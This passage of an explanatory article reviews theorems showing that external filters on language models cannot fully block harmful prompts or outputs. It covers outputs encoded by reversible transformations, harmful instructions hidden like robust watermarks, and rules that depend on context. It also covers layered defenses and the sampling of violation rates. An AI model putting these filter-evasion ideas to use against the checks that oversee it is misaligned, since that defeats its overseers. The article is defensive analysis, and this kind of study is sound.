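The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers, but add that checking what programs do is also hard in practice. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is always right. A cautious filter can reject every program it fails to verify, but it will then reject many good ones. The strictest version permits only outputs from an approved list. Glukhov and colleagues accept this as a way to reduce the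 risk, though it makes the model much less useful.

Their second theorem covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output when a user asks, and that a text counts as forbidden if the recipient can turn it back into a forbidden text. The filter sees only the output and does not know which transformations the user can reverse. Under these assumptions, the filter must permit every text or none. Suppose it permits a text p and forbids a text q. Some reversible transformation turns q into p, and the user may know how to reverse it. By the second assumption, p is then forbidden too, which is a contradiction.

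This standard is so strict that even "Good morning" is suspect if the recipient might read something else in it. Glukhov and colleagues concede that real models make mistakes when they transform text, and that attackers usually don't know exactly which outputs a filter permits. The theorem also concerns a filter that has access only to the output, so it does not directly apply to a system that reads hidden states, which carry some information about the request as well.

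In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask what a filter can do with limited computing time. Their proofs rely on time-lock puzzles, which can be created quickly but solved only with a long computation. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but have not proved it.

| What the filter does | What the theorem rules out | Main conditions |
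|---|---|---|
| Rejects harmful prompts | Telling some harmful prompts from innocent ones | The filter is much faster than the model, and innocent prompts are varied |
| Rejects harmful outputs | Telling one model's harmful outputs from another's harmless ones | The proof constructs both the harmful model and the standard of harm |
| Edits prompts | Removing the harm by edits from a given class | A watermark exists that survives every edit in that class |

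The result about edits is the closest to correction, because it lets the filter change a prompt instead of rejecting it. If a watermark hidden in a prompt can survive every edit that keeps the prompt's meaning, a harmful instruction can survive in the same way. Ball and colleagues note that no current watermarking method is this robust.

Each theorem shows that some model defeats every filter of the given kind, but not that today's models do. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but say that artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The result about outputs also relies on a specially constructed standard of harm. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

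They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, which include systems that embed a finished text with a separate encoder. Steering systems and probes use the model's internal states. The theorems assume that a filter has no access to these states, so they leave open whether such access is enough for safety.

### Rules that the text alone cannot settle

We can find rules that a region cannot enforce without using cryptography. Suppose a software agent proposes the command "Delete the folder named archive." On one computer the folder holds copies of files that also exist elsewhere, while on another it holds the only copy of a company's accounts. The command is identical in both cases, so it has the same embedding, and any region that allows it on one computer also allows it on the other.

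If the folder holds the only copy of its contents on one computer in 50, a region that permits the command allows every destructive deletion, while a region that forbids it blocks 49 harmless deletions for every destructive one. More training examples would not help, because the harmless and destructive deletions lie at the same point in embedding space. Nor would moving the vector, because no rewording makes the deletion safe where the folder holds the only copy.

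The same problem arises whenever a rule depends on something outside the text.

| The rule depends on | Text | Permitted if | Forbidden if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | "The bridge is open." | The bridge is open | The bridge closed this morning |
| Who is asking | The highest safe dose of a sedative | A nurse is asking | A child is asking |
| Several outputs together | "Ms Hart lives at number 14." | The user does not know the street | An earlier reply named the street |
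| What a command does | "Delete the folder named archive." | Copies exist elsewhere | The folder holds the only copy |

A hidden state can help with some of these, because it depends on the whole conversation. It may reflect that the chatbot named Ms Hart's street two messages ago, but not that it did so in a separate conversation. The state can also reflect a user's claim to be a nurse, though not whether the claim is true. Glukhov and colleagues argue that the problem of combined outputs affects every kind of filter, including one that judges each individual output perfectly.

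Engineers who control machines avoid much of this difficulty by measuring the surroundings. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, for example, recomputed its boundary at every step from the state of the machine. A text system's limit could similarly depend on outside facts, as in w·z ≤ τ(c), where c records whether a backup exists. But once software can check for a backup, a plain instruction to refuse the deletion without one is simpler and more reliable than any geometric constraint.

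Ball and colleagues argue that in some situations the only way to judge the harm of an action is to carry it out. In those situations, an operator can make the action reversible, for example by moving a folder to a recycle bin for 30 days instead of deleting it immediately.

### A lower rate of violations

A region can still be useful despite all these limits. Tran and colleagues present BarrierSteer as one layer of protection complementing others, and warn that low attack success rates can create a false sense of security. Glukhov and colleagues note that computer security often deals with problems that have no complete solution, and they recommend its standard tools, such as access controls and user monitoring.

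An operator can also measure the rate of violations directly. If people read 300 randomly chosen replies and find no violation, the true rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This test covers the vector, the region and the decoder together, because the readers judge the final text against the rule itself. The estimate holds only while future conversations resemble the sample, so it gives no assurance against a new attack. Readers can also miss violations that depend on facts they don't know.

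How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. If a region stops 90 per cent of violations and an independent check stops 90 per cent of the rest, 1 per cent get through. If both miss the same texts, as much as 10 per cent can get through. Two classifiers trained on similar data are likely to share errors. A permission system that prevents the agent from deleting the accounts does not depend on the command's wording, so it still blocks the deletion when the classifier misses the command.
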